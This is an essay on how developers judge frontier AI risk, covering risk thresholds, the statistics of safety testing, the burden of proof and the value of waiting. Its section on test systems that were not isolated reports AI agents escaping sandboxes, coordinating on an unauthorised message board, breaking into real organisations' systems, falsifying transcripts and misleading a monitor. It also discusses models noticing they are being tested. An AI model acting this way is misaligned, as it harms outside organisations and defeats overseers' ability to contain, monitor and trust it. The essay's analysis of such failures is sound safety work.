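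Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), nevertheless argue that AI developers should state how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might require that a system not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because the limits concern the harm itself. But they recognise that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so for now they recommend that companies use these limits to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by those thresholds.

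Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a government accepts at most a one in 1,000 chance per year that a model will lead to a mass poisoning, and police expect 50 groups a year to try. Each group's chance of success with the model's help must then be no more than about one in 50,000. Specialists would identify the skills a group would need to have a higher chance than that, and testers would check whether the model provides them. Critics can challenge each number. For example, if the police had missed half the groups, the limit for each would fall to one in 100,000. A threshold such as CB-1 isn't derived from numbers like these, so critics can say that it seems too high or too low but can't identify the assumption responsible.

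European law takes a middle position. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can express the result in words, numbers or a mixture, so a grid that rates a risk "unlikely" and "high impact" is enough. They must also say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and define measurable risk levels based on what their models can do. They must leave a margin for error and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

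### Where developers give numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic publish many percentages, but mostly for things they can count. OpenAI reports how often Astra refuses forbidden requests, and Anthropic defines accelerated research numerically. Both state their main conclusions about catastrophes in words. Each gives a reason for caution about precision, though neither offers it specifically as a reason for omitting probabilities. OpenAI cites the unforeseen complexity of each new model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or what protections will then make it safe.

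In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues used a method from safety engineering to put a number on their confidence in a safety case, which argued that a model could not help with serious cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt improved the argument, because people who have to put a figure on each part discover which parts they are least sure of. Both sides of the philosophical dispute could accept this finding, since a critical rationalist can use the figures to decide where to direct criticism and then discard them.

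Developers could also say more without claiming precision they lack. A company that won't announce a probability of disaster could still state the probability above which it would withhold the model, and say it is confident that the true figure is lower. Critics would then have a specific claim to dispute.

OpenAI's latest proposal uses a different kind of number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, together with other tests. For the first limit,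 it would ask whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

Companies already measure perplexity, so they could not easily dispute whether a model had passed a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also measures ability, not danger, so somebody would still have to judge how likely a disaster becomes as a model passes each limit, and how strong the safeguards must then be.

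## How much does surviving tests and criticism show about rare failures?

Before a release, AI developers mostly publish tests that a model or its safeguards have passed. A long run of passes is good evidence against a common failure, but it shows little about a rare one, which the tests would probably have missed anyway. If the tests resemble real use, a developer can use simple arithmetic to work out how many passes would be good evidence against a rare failure.

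### What 71 passes show

In the release example, full release is the best option only if p, the chance that the safeguards fail, is below 1/24, or about 4.2%. Suppose the developer could rehearse the entire release many times, with fresh attackers each time, and the safeguards held every time. If p were 1/24 or more, the chance of n passes in a row would be at most (23/24)^n, which first drops below 5% when n is 71. After 71 passes, the developer could therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 1/24.

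Smaller risks need more runs, roughly 3 divided by the risk:

| Claim about p | Failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 24 | 71 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If one rehearsal failed, the developer would need 112 runs in total to make the same claim about 1/24. It would also have to leave the safeguards unchanged, because repairing the fault would make the system different from the one that passed the earlier runs.

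A Bayesian gets nearly the same result. If she starts with a uniform prior, considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after 71 passes she is about 95% sure that p is below 1/24. Her average estimate of p is 1/73, or about 1.4%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the general formula, which gives an expected chance of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials. They say Bayesian and classical methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs.

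However, a Bayesian who maximises expected utility would choose full release after 23 passes, because she acts on her average estimate, which by then has fallen below 1/24. She needs 71 passes only if she also wants to be 95% sure that full release is the best option.

Testers seldom rehearse a whole release. They usually try one attack at a time, while a released model may face many. If the developer expects 1,000 independent attacks, it needs about 70,000 test attacks, all unsuccessful, to be 95% confident that the chance of any attack succeeding after release is below 1/24. If each test rehearsed a whole release, 71 unsuccessful tests would be enough.

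### When nobody can run enough tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini considered programs that control aircraft and trains, some of which must fail less than once in a billion hours. They showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the odds are even that it will run that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of observation. Someone who gives a program even odds of running another million hours after testing it for only 1,000 must essentially have believed this before the test began.

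In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli published a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers would have to wait for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take over a million years with one copy of the system and about 114 years with 10,000 copies, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

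Repairing faults as they appear has limited benefit, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini describe some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers would still need a long run without failures to show that it had not.

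Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 days. A developer can test a filter millions of times overnight, but a popular filter also handles millions of real requests a day, so the number of tests doesn't far exceed the number of real requests.

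Engineers have other kinds of evidence, such as the record of the team that wrote the program or a mathematical proof that the design is correct. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence helped, but not enough to make up for what testing can't show. A proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Engineers can also compare the outputs of several versions of a program written by separate teams, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international standard for safety-critical electronics also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

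### Relying on only part of a prior

A Bayesian can combine tests with other evidence by including that evidence in her prior. But she must then state a probability for every possible value of p, which few engineers could defend. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues proposed an alternative now called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the part of the prior she is willing to defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

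Suppose that before any tests, the developer will say only that there is a 50% chance that p is 1% or less. In the least favourable case, p is equally likely to be exactly 1% or just above 1/24, because these values are the hardest to tell apart by testing. After 71 passes, the developer can be at least 91% sure that p is no higher than 1/24, whatever the rest of its prior is. It needs 91 passes to be 95% sure.

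The method works like the cautious rules for credal sets, since the assessor considers many priors and relies on the worst one. It also shares their weakness. If the developer won't state any starting confidence, the least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to p being above 1/24, and no number of passes can change that. Very small risks are also still hard to demonstrate. A developer that starts 50% sure that p is at most one in ten million needs about 3.3 million passes to be 95% sure that p is at most one in a million.

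### Would a faulty system have failed?

By Deborah Mayo's standard, a test is severe only if a false claim would probably have failed it, so how strongly a record supports a claim depends on the claim. The 71 rehearsals severely test the claim that p is below 1/24, because if p were 1/24 or higher, there would be at least a 95% chance of a failure. They hardly test the claim that p is below one in a million, because even if p were one in a thousand, the safeguards would have a 93% chance of passing every time.

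The same standard applies when critics have found no fault in a release plan. An afternoon's discussion might be likely to expose a missing budget, but not a software flaw that nobody knows about.

### Test systems that were not isolated

In July 2026, two AI companies learned that their models could reach the outside world during safety tests, which the companies had assumed was impossible. Because of that assumption, they had considered it safe to switch off some of the usual safeguards in order to measure how well the models could break into computer systems.

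OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had "tested and validated" its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But its models used previously unknown flaws in a supporting service to reach the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

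OpenAI already had evidence against its assumption. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and some unauthorised internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed the tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The plan to resume testing was therefore unrefuted only as far as the people in charge knew. A company that acts on unrefuted plans needs a way to get objections to whoever makes the decision.

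OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had an open connection, and neither company knew. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

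The two assumptions had faced different amounts of criticism. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but not well enough to expose the flaws that its models later found. Anthropic could have discovered its mistake by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. Reading transcripts would have taken far more work than that check and been a much less severe test. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4% chance of coming across one of the six that showed a break-in.

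Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now expects testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. The incidents involved one false assumption about safeguards, and the company had made another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons were off for eleven months on contractors' chats.

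Anthropic also had to withdraw an explanation. In July it said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later tested this explanation on one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, by editing the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then running the model again from that point. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, better evidence should have stopped it. But the model acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. The test was fairly severe because the July explanation implied a result that did not occur.

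### What goes wrong when the system is an AI model

The calculation of 71 passes assumes the runs are independent. OpenAI's agents broke that assumption when they began sharing discoveries, and METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. It would have been wrong to count their results as 1,200 separate measurements of one agent's ability.

Tests of ability also depend on how well testers draw that ability out, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning were the main driver of its incident. Someone who had tested one agent alone with a small budget could easily have concluded that the model was incapable of such an attack. So when a model fails at a dangerous task, the attempt is a severe test of the claim that it can't do the task only if the testers gave it about as much help as a determined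 user would.

The tests must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testers should choose inputs like those the program will receive in practice, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. Matching real use is harder for AI models because people use them for so many purposes. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise in which the signs of simulation were mixed and the task had no permitted solution. It describes building tests that reflect a model's behaviour in use as an open research problem. In a separate study of automated alignment research, Anthropic acknowledged that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

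OpenAI's results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. Removing those tasks as uninformative would have removed most of the conditions under which the trouble arose. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

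Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Repeating a test a thousand times won't reveal a model's flaw if the model detects the test every time and behaves well.

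After the incidents, Anthropic recreated the conditions in a simulation and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into another organisation's system. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But the newer models did it only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might be safer in a real situation, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 appears to have done. The percentages don't show which is true, and Anthropic warns against reading them as rates for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one attempt to address this problem, a measure of how easily its test transcripts can be told apart from real use.

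Even the records need checking, since METR estimated that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had used what it learned from that incident to improve its monitoring methods. If the monitors it tried included those improvements, catching a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test than catching the same behaviour again.

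### Doubt about the argument itself

A developer can calculate a tiny risk correctly from assumptions that are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the argument is sound. To find the overall probability, people have to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

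P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01, which is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the developer's figure. If the developer refined its calculation and got one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 2,000. The developer could reduce the risk much more by looking for mistakes in the argument.

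Applying the same formula to the 71 rehearsals changes the conclusion. Suppose that after the tests, the developer still sees a 10% chance that they were unrepresentative, and would put the chance of failure at 50% if they were. Its estimate of p rises from 1.4% to about 6.2%, so staged release becomes the best option. More rehearsals of the same kind would not change this, because the doubt about the tests alone adds 5 percentage points to p, and full release is the best option only if p is below 4.2%.

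Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the safety argument had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a thousand chance of disaster, the overall risk would be one in a billion, at least 10³¹ times Mangano's figure.

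This reasoning needs limits, because anyone can oppose any plan by inventing a large enough doubt. A flawed argument may also have a true conclusion, so the 1% in the developer's example needs its own defence. Physicists could also support their conclusion by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the earth and denser stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Separate arguments help a great deal. If the developer had two arguments, each sufficient to establish the one in a million figure and each with an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the overall risk would fall to about 1 in 38,000. But AI developers' arguments often share an assumption. If two sets of tests both depend on the model not recognising them, one mistake could undermine both.

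### Can a safety case have a confidence level?

A safety case usually depends on many claims. Suppose one depends on ten claims all being true, and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the claims are independent, 95% if they can only be false together, and 50% if no two can be false at once. So the developer can't work out its overall confidence without knowing how the claims are related. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that people combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

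Researchers have since proposed many ways to do this calculation. Some draw a network of claims and assign a probability to each link, while others keep separate scores for belief, disbelief and ignorance. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposals in 2017. They found that supporters usually defended a method with an example in which it gave a sensible answer, not with an experiment or a study of past systems. They showed that the methods could give implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without further evidence that they work.

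Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby, who developed the Assurance 2.0 approach to safety cases, don't think one number is enough. They ask whether the argument is logically sound, what probability its evidence supports, whether its writers have looked hard for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which doubts are acceptable, and a critic could fairly ask whether that person's past judgements have been reliable.

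Developers could collect evidence about whether they are overconfident. Nobody can check a claim about a one-in-a-million catastrophe against a record, but a safety case also contains ordinary claims that staff can check within a day, such as that a filter is running or a test machine is offline. If a developer gives 95% confidence to each of 200 such claims, about ten should turn out to be false. If inspectors find 30 false claims, the developer has been too confident and should have less confidence in the claims that nobody can check.

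## Who should bear the burden of proof, and when is it worth waiting?

After three months of failed attacks on a model's safeguards, nobody has refuted either the claim that they will hold after release or the claim that they will fail. A developer that acts on unrefuted claims therefore needs a default for which one to assume in the meantime, and that default determines whether it can release the model. Under the rule "release unless someone shows that the model is dangerous", it can release the model fully, because no tester has broken the safeguards. Under the rule "hold unless someone shows that the model is safe", it can't even begin a staged release on the same evidence, because no finite number of tests shows that safeguards will never fail.

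### Choosing a default

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2017) coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who put the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike and treat the other as true until someone conclusively refutes it. He had in mind two colleagues who doubted that people could build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, by 2100. By his account, they treated "it can't happen by 2100" like "all swans are white", as a claim that stands until somebody produces a counterexample. They dismissed any evidence short of that, he said, as showing a "mere logical possibility". He replied that an opponent could just as well assume that superintelligence is within reach until somebody proves there is an insurmountable obstacle. He thought both positions were arbitrary and wanted people to treat the two hypotheses alike.

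Popper would have agreed, since he asked critics to attack doing nothing as hard as doing something. But while both hypotheses survive, the developer can't decide what to do just by treating them alike, and the payoffs help more. In the release example, full release is the best option only if the safeguards are at least 23 times as likely to hold as to fail, while staged release is better than not releasing if the odds that they hold are better than 4 to 3. Supporters of full release should therefore have to produce much stronger evidence than supporters of staged release, and a single default for "release" hides that difference. The rule-out standard has a similar rationale, because safeguards usually cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

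It also matters who would suffer from a mistake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a bridge that has started to open, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse, and Häggström points out that with AI far more is at stake, the companies have no reliable estimate of the risk, and, unlike the driver, they haven't asked the people they put at risk. He concludes that developers should have to demonstrate convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

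The last two differences support his conclusion, but the first does so only if the unknown risk might be substantial. Häggström accepts that nobody should worry about a risk of 10⁻³⁰. He puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, and his argument relies heavily on that judgement.

He also warns against setting an acceptable risk for each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from AI development as a whole. If developers instead accepted 2% for every new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be less than half. A developer may therefore meet its burden of proof for one model even though the industry as a whole has not met it.

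### The precautionary principle

Many people use the precautionary principle to choose a default. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted similar wording on environmental protection in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* attributes their position to the precautionary principle, which it describes as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

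In the strong form, people must not go ahead until someone has disproved the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, quotes an interpretation broad enough to cover both forms, since it would justify regulation when the evidence is unclear and also "until the risk is disproved".

The weak form is easy to accept, but people who accept it can still disagree about how much to give up for protection. The strong form is definite, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it forbids every option, including delay. Suppose the developer's model could find security flaws in hospital computers. If the developer holds the model back, criminals may find those flaws first, and nobody can disprove that risk either. Someone who applied the strong form consistently would have to reject full release, staged release and holding the model back.

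The philosopher Daniel Steel seems to have given the best reply. He argues that people should hold a precaution to the same standard of evidence as the activity it is meant to prevent, and should choose precautions in proportion to the danger. For instance, the developer might reject any option that could credibly lose more than 500 units. Full release fails this test because critics have explained how it could lose 1,000. Staged release can lose only 80 and holding gives up at most 100, so both pass.

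This answers Sunstein's objection to the principle, though someone still has to judge which dangers are credible. The principle also works only if at least one option is free of catastrophic risk. If holding the model back could also lead to a catastrophe, the developer has to compare the two risks, and the principle provides no way to do that.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) argues that precautions can be justified even if we don't expect a disaster. He says we should allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. Since we shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control of our future, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures, though he leaves open which measures.

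Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as the size of the danger, as with the rule-out standard. If two people agree that a risk is "small but credible", one may mean 1% and the other 0.01%, and so they may disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much to spend on reducing it.

One commenter on Chappell's post, fergusq, put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1%, because current systems lack abilities he thinks it would need. He added that plenty of people already work on AI safety and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell replied that a decade of extraordinary progress is much more likely than an average one to produce superintelligence. That seems right, but it doesn't establish a figure. Another commenter pointed out that ten years without superintelligence wouldn't refute an estimate of either 2% or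 0.002%.

Estimates of extinction risk can be fragile. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extinction probabilities, listed five things that must all happen before AI takes over, guessed the chance of each, and multiplied them to get about 1%. He preferred a figure nearer one in 10,000, partly because predictions of apocalypse have a bad record. Another reader replied that with many routes to disaster and many companies, the chance of at least one going wrong is higher than the chance for any single route.

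Other readers objected that the harms of restriction are also uncertain and may be enormous, and that advocates of precaution often don't count them. There is some evidence of such harms in medicine. Gans (2024), in a paper on how fast society should adopt AI, cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after it seemed that the law might extend manufacturers' liability. Patients lose something when inventors give up. But extinction is irreversible, while people can usually lift a restriction that turns out to be a mistake, so being equally unsure about the two harms is no reason to treat them as equally large.

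*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* adds that a risk that is hard to analyse can stay worrying even if it is tiny, because nobody can become confident that it is. If so, part of the concern about AI reflects how little people understand it. That is a reason to pay for better evidence, and perhaps to wait for it.

### Are stories of doom unfalsifiable?

Critics of AI safety also appeal to Popper. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of the AI company Mechanize (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop goals alien to ours and kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

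Barnett and his colleagues say a credible theory should also make testable predictions about the weaker systems that come before superintelligence. They don't demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares instead discount friendly behaviour as learned imitation, and compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. They say the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites, such as blackmail and flattery, looks human rather than alien. They also argue that developers have made models safer by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them, and can keep doing so as models gradually become more powerful.

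In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies point by point, arguing that some behaviour does look alien, such as GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. S.K. also argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so the fact that models haven't tried tells us little. The second point is stronger, because a model with bad goals but no chance of success might behave just as well as a harmless one.

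Other defenders say the charge applies equally to the optimists. If both sides expect much the same behaviour until AI systems can overpower us, observations before then can't refute either side. Critics answer that someone who claims to be 99% sure of doom should understand AI well enough to predict something distinctive beforehand. Both points seem right. Suppose someone thinks the doom theory is 10% likely to be true. If both theories predict that today's models will mostly behave well, good behaviour leaves her at 10%. If good behaviour had only an even chance under the doom theory but was certain under the optimists' theory, she should drop to about 5%. She has no grounds for 99% or zero in either case.

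Pessimists and optimists can both cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as support. Pessimists can point out that AI agents worked together to break into another company's systems, and optimists can point out that the companies found the problem and changed their procedures. The incident would have been a real test only if each side had said beforehand what it expected.

The charge of unfalsifiability is a good reason to distrust near-certainty but a poor reason to ignore the risk, because a much smaller probability can be enough to justify precautions.

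### Can an urgent decision wait for a refutation?

In a talk on science and urgent decisions, Häggström (2020) contrasted two attitudes that correspond roughly to Bayesianism and Popper's falsificationism. He argued that both have a place in scientific thinking, but that the Popperian one is unsuitable when a decision is urgent. His examples included the atomic bomb, covid-19 and AI.

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but wrote that further work was "highly desirable". Scientific papers often end that way, but the people in charge of the bomb had to either carry out the test with the question open or postpone it. Häggström sees a parallel in GPT-4. OpenAI's report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and called for further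 research, but OpenAI still released the model.

His objection succeeds against anyone who ignores a danger until it has been demonstrated, because the disaster itself may be the first proof. It is weaker against Popper's advice to criticise every proposal, including proposals to delay. The physicists could have compared testing the bomb at once with testing it after another month of calculation. But to choose, they would have needed some idea of what the extra month might reveal and what would be lost by waiting.

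### What waiting is worth

The same calculation applies to the release example. Suppose the developer can run a test that will show for certain whether the safeguards hold, and that waiting for the result lowers utility by 10 units. If the safeguards hold, the developer releases the model to everyone, for a utility of 90. If they fail, it withholds the model, for a utility of −10. The expected utility of waiting is 90(1 − p) − 10p, or 90 − 100p, where p is the probability that the safeguards fail.

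Immediate full release is worth 100 − 1100p, so waiting is better whenever p exceeds 1%. Immediate staged release is worth 60 − 140p, which is worse than waiting at any p. The developer should skip the test and hold the model only if p is above 90%.

| Plan | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 89 | 45 | −120 |
| Staged release now | 58.6 | 53 | 32 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 89 | 85 | 70 |
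| Wait for a test that misses half of all faulty safeguards | 84 | 60 | 30 |

The benefit comes from being able to act on the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, draws on financial theory to compare deploying a system at once, trying it on a small scale, and waiting. Waiting is valuable there because the company can see how the technology develops before it pays a cost it can't recover. According to the study, this reasoning requires a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. A developer that paused for six months without testing anything would lose 10 units and still face the same choice.

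A staged release can also serve as the test. Suppose it reveals the same facts, and the developer again ends up with 90 if the safeguards hold but loses 80 if they fail. This plan is worth 90 − 170p, or 81.5 when p is 5%. That is slightly worse than a perfect laboratory test but far better than a staged release from which the developer learns nothing. A staged release may also be the only way to get the information, since outsiders may use methods that no laboratory would try.

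Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt new technology, partly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger when regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use, especially if people can reverse the adoption. His argument fits common, repairable failures well, but it doesn't fit a failure that leaves no one able to respond, because nobody could use what it taught them.

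### When waiting is worth less

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the test would expose faulty safeguards only half the time but never raise a false alarm. Waiting would then beat immediate full release only if p is above 2%, and immediate staged release would beat waiting if p is between about 6.5% and 25%. At 20%, the developer would choose staged release even after a pass, so the test helps only by catching some faults before they cause a loss of 80 units. This saves 8 units on average, less than the 10 lost by waiting. If the model could detect the test and always passed, the developer would lose those 10 units and learn nothing.

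Rivals can increase the loss from waiting. If the total loss from delay is c, waiting for a perfect test beats full release when p exceeds c/1000, and it beats staged release at any p as long as c is below 40. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a less careful company will launch during the delay and do 50 units of harm that an immediate release would have prevented. That adds an expected loss of 40, which raises c from 10 to 50, and waiting then beats staged release only if p is above 25%.

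An agreement to slow down together would remove much of this extra cost. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and requiring more transparency from developers. In an interview that Reed summarises, the guest suggests fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially. He also thinks a pause would do little damage to growth, because society could spend years learning to use the models it already has. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has signed such an agreement, so a developer can't count on one.

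Delay may also do harm directly, because people now alive will die of ageing and disease, and superintelligence might save many of them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

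Bostrom's comparison can favour delaying surgery. Suppose the surgery kills 20% of patients today, and better technique will reduce that to 10% in a year and 8% in two, while the disease kills 5% of those still waiting each year. The chance of survival is 80% now, 85.5% after one year and 83% after two, so the patient should wait one year. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom similarly recommends fast progress towards human-level AI and then a brief pause before full deployment.

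Bostrom's results depend on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Even under Bostrom's assumptions, the ideal delay depends on how fast safety improves, which is as hard to forecast as the risk.

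### What a critical rationalist can accept

A critical rationalist can use part of this reasoning without any credences. With a perfect test and a delay that lowers the payoff by 10, waiting yields 90 if the safeguards hold and −10 if they fail, compared with 60 and −80 for immediate staged release. Someone who accepts these payoffs can therefore reject immediate staged release because waiting does better in both cases.

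Full release, by contrast, does 10 units better than waiting for the test if the safeguards hold. The objection that it risks losing 1,000 units to avoid a delay that loses 10 is decisive only if failure is more likely than 1%. The argument against staged release also fails if the test is imperfect, because a developer that goes on to full release after a misleading pass loses 1,010 units, far more than it would have lost in a failed staged release.

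Critics can also reject some delays without estimating anything. They can ask what the developer will test, when the test will finish, and which result would lead the developer to release the model. If no possible result would change the decision, the developer has no reason to delay release for the test.
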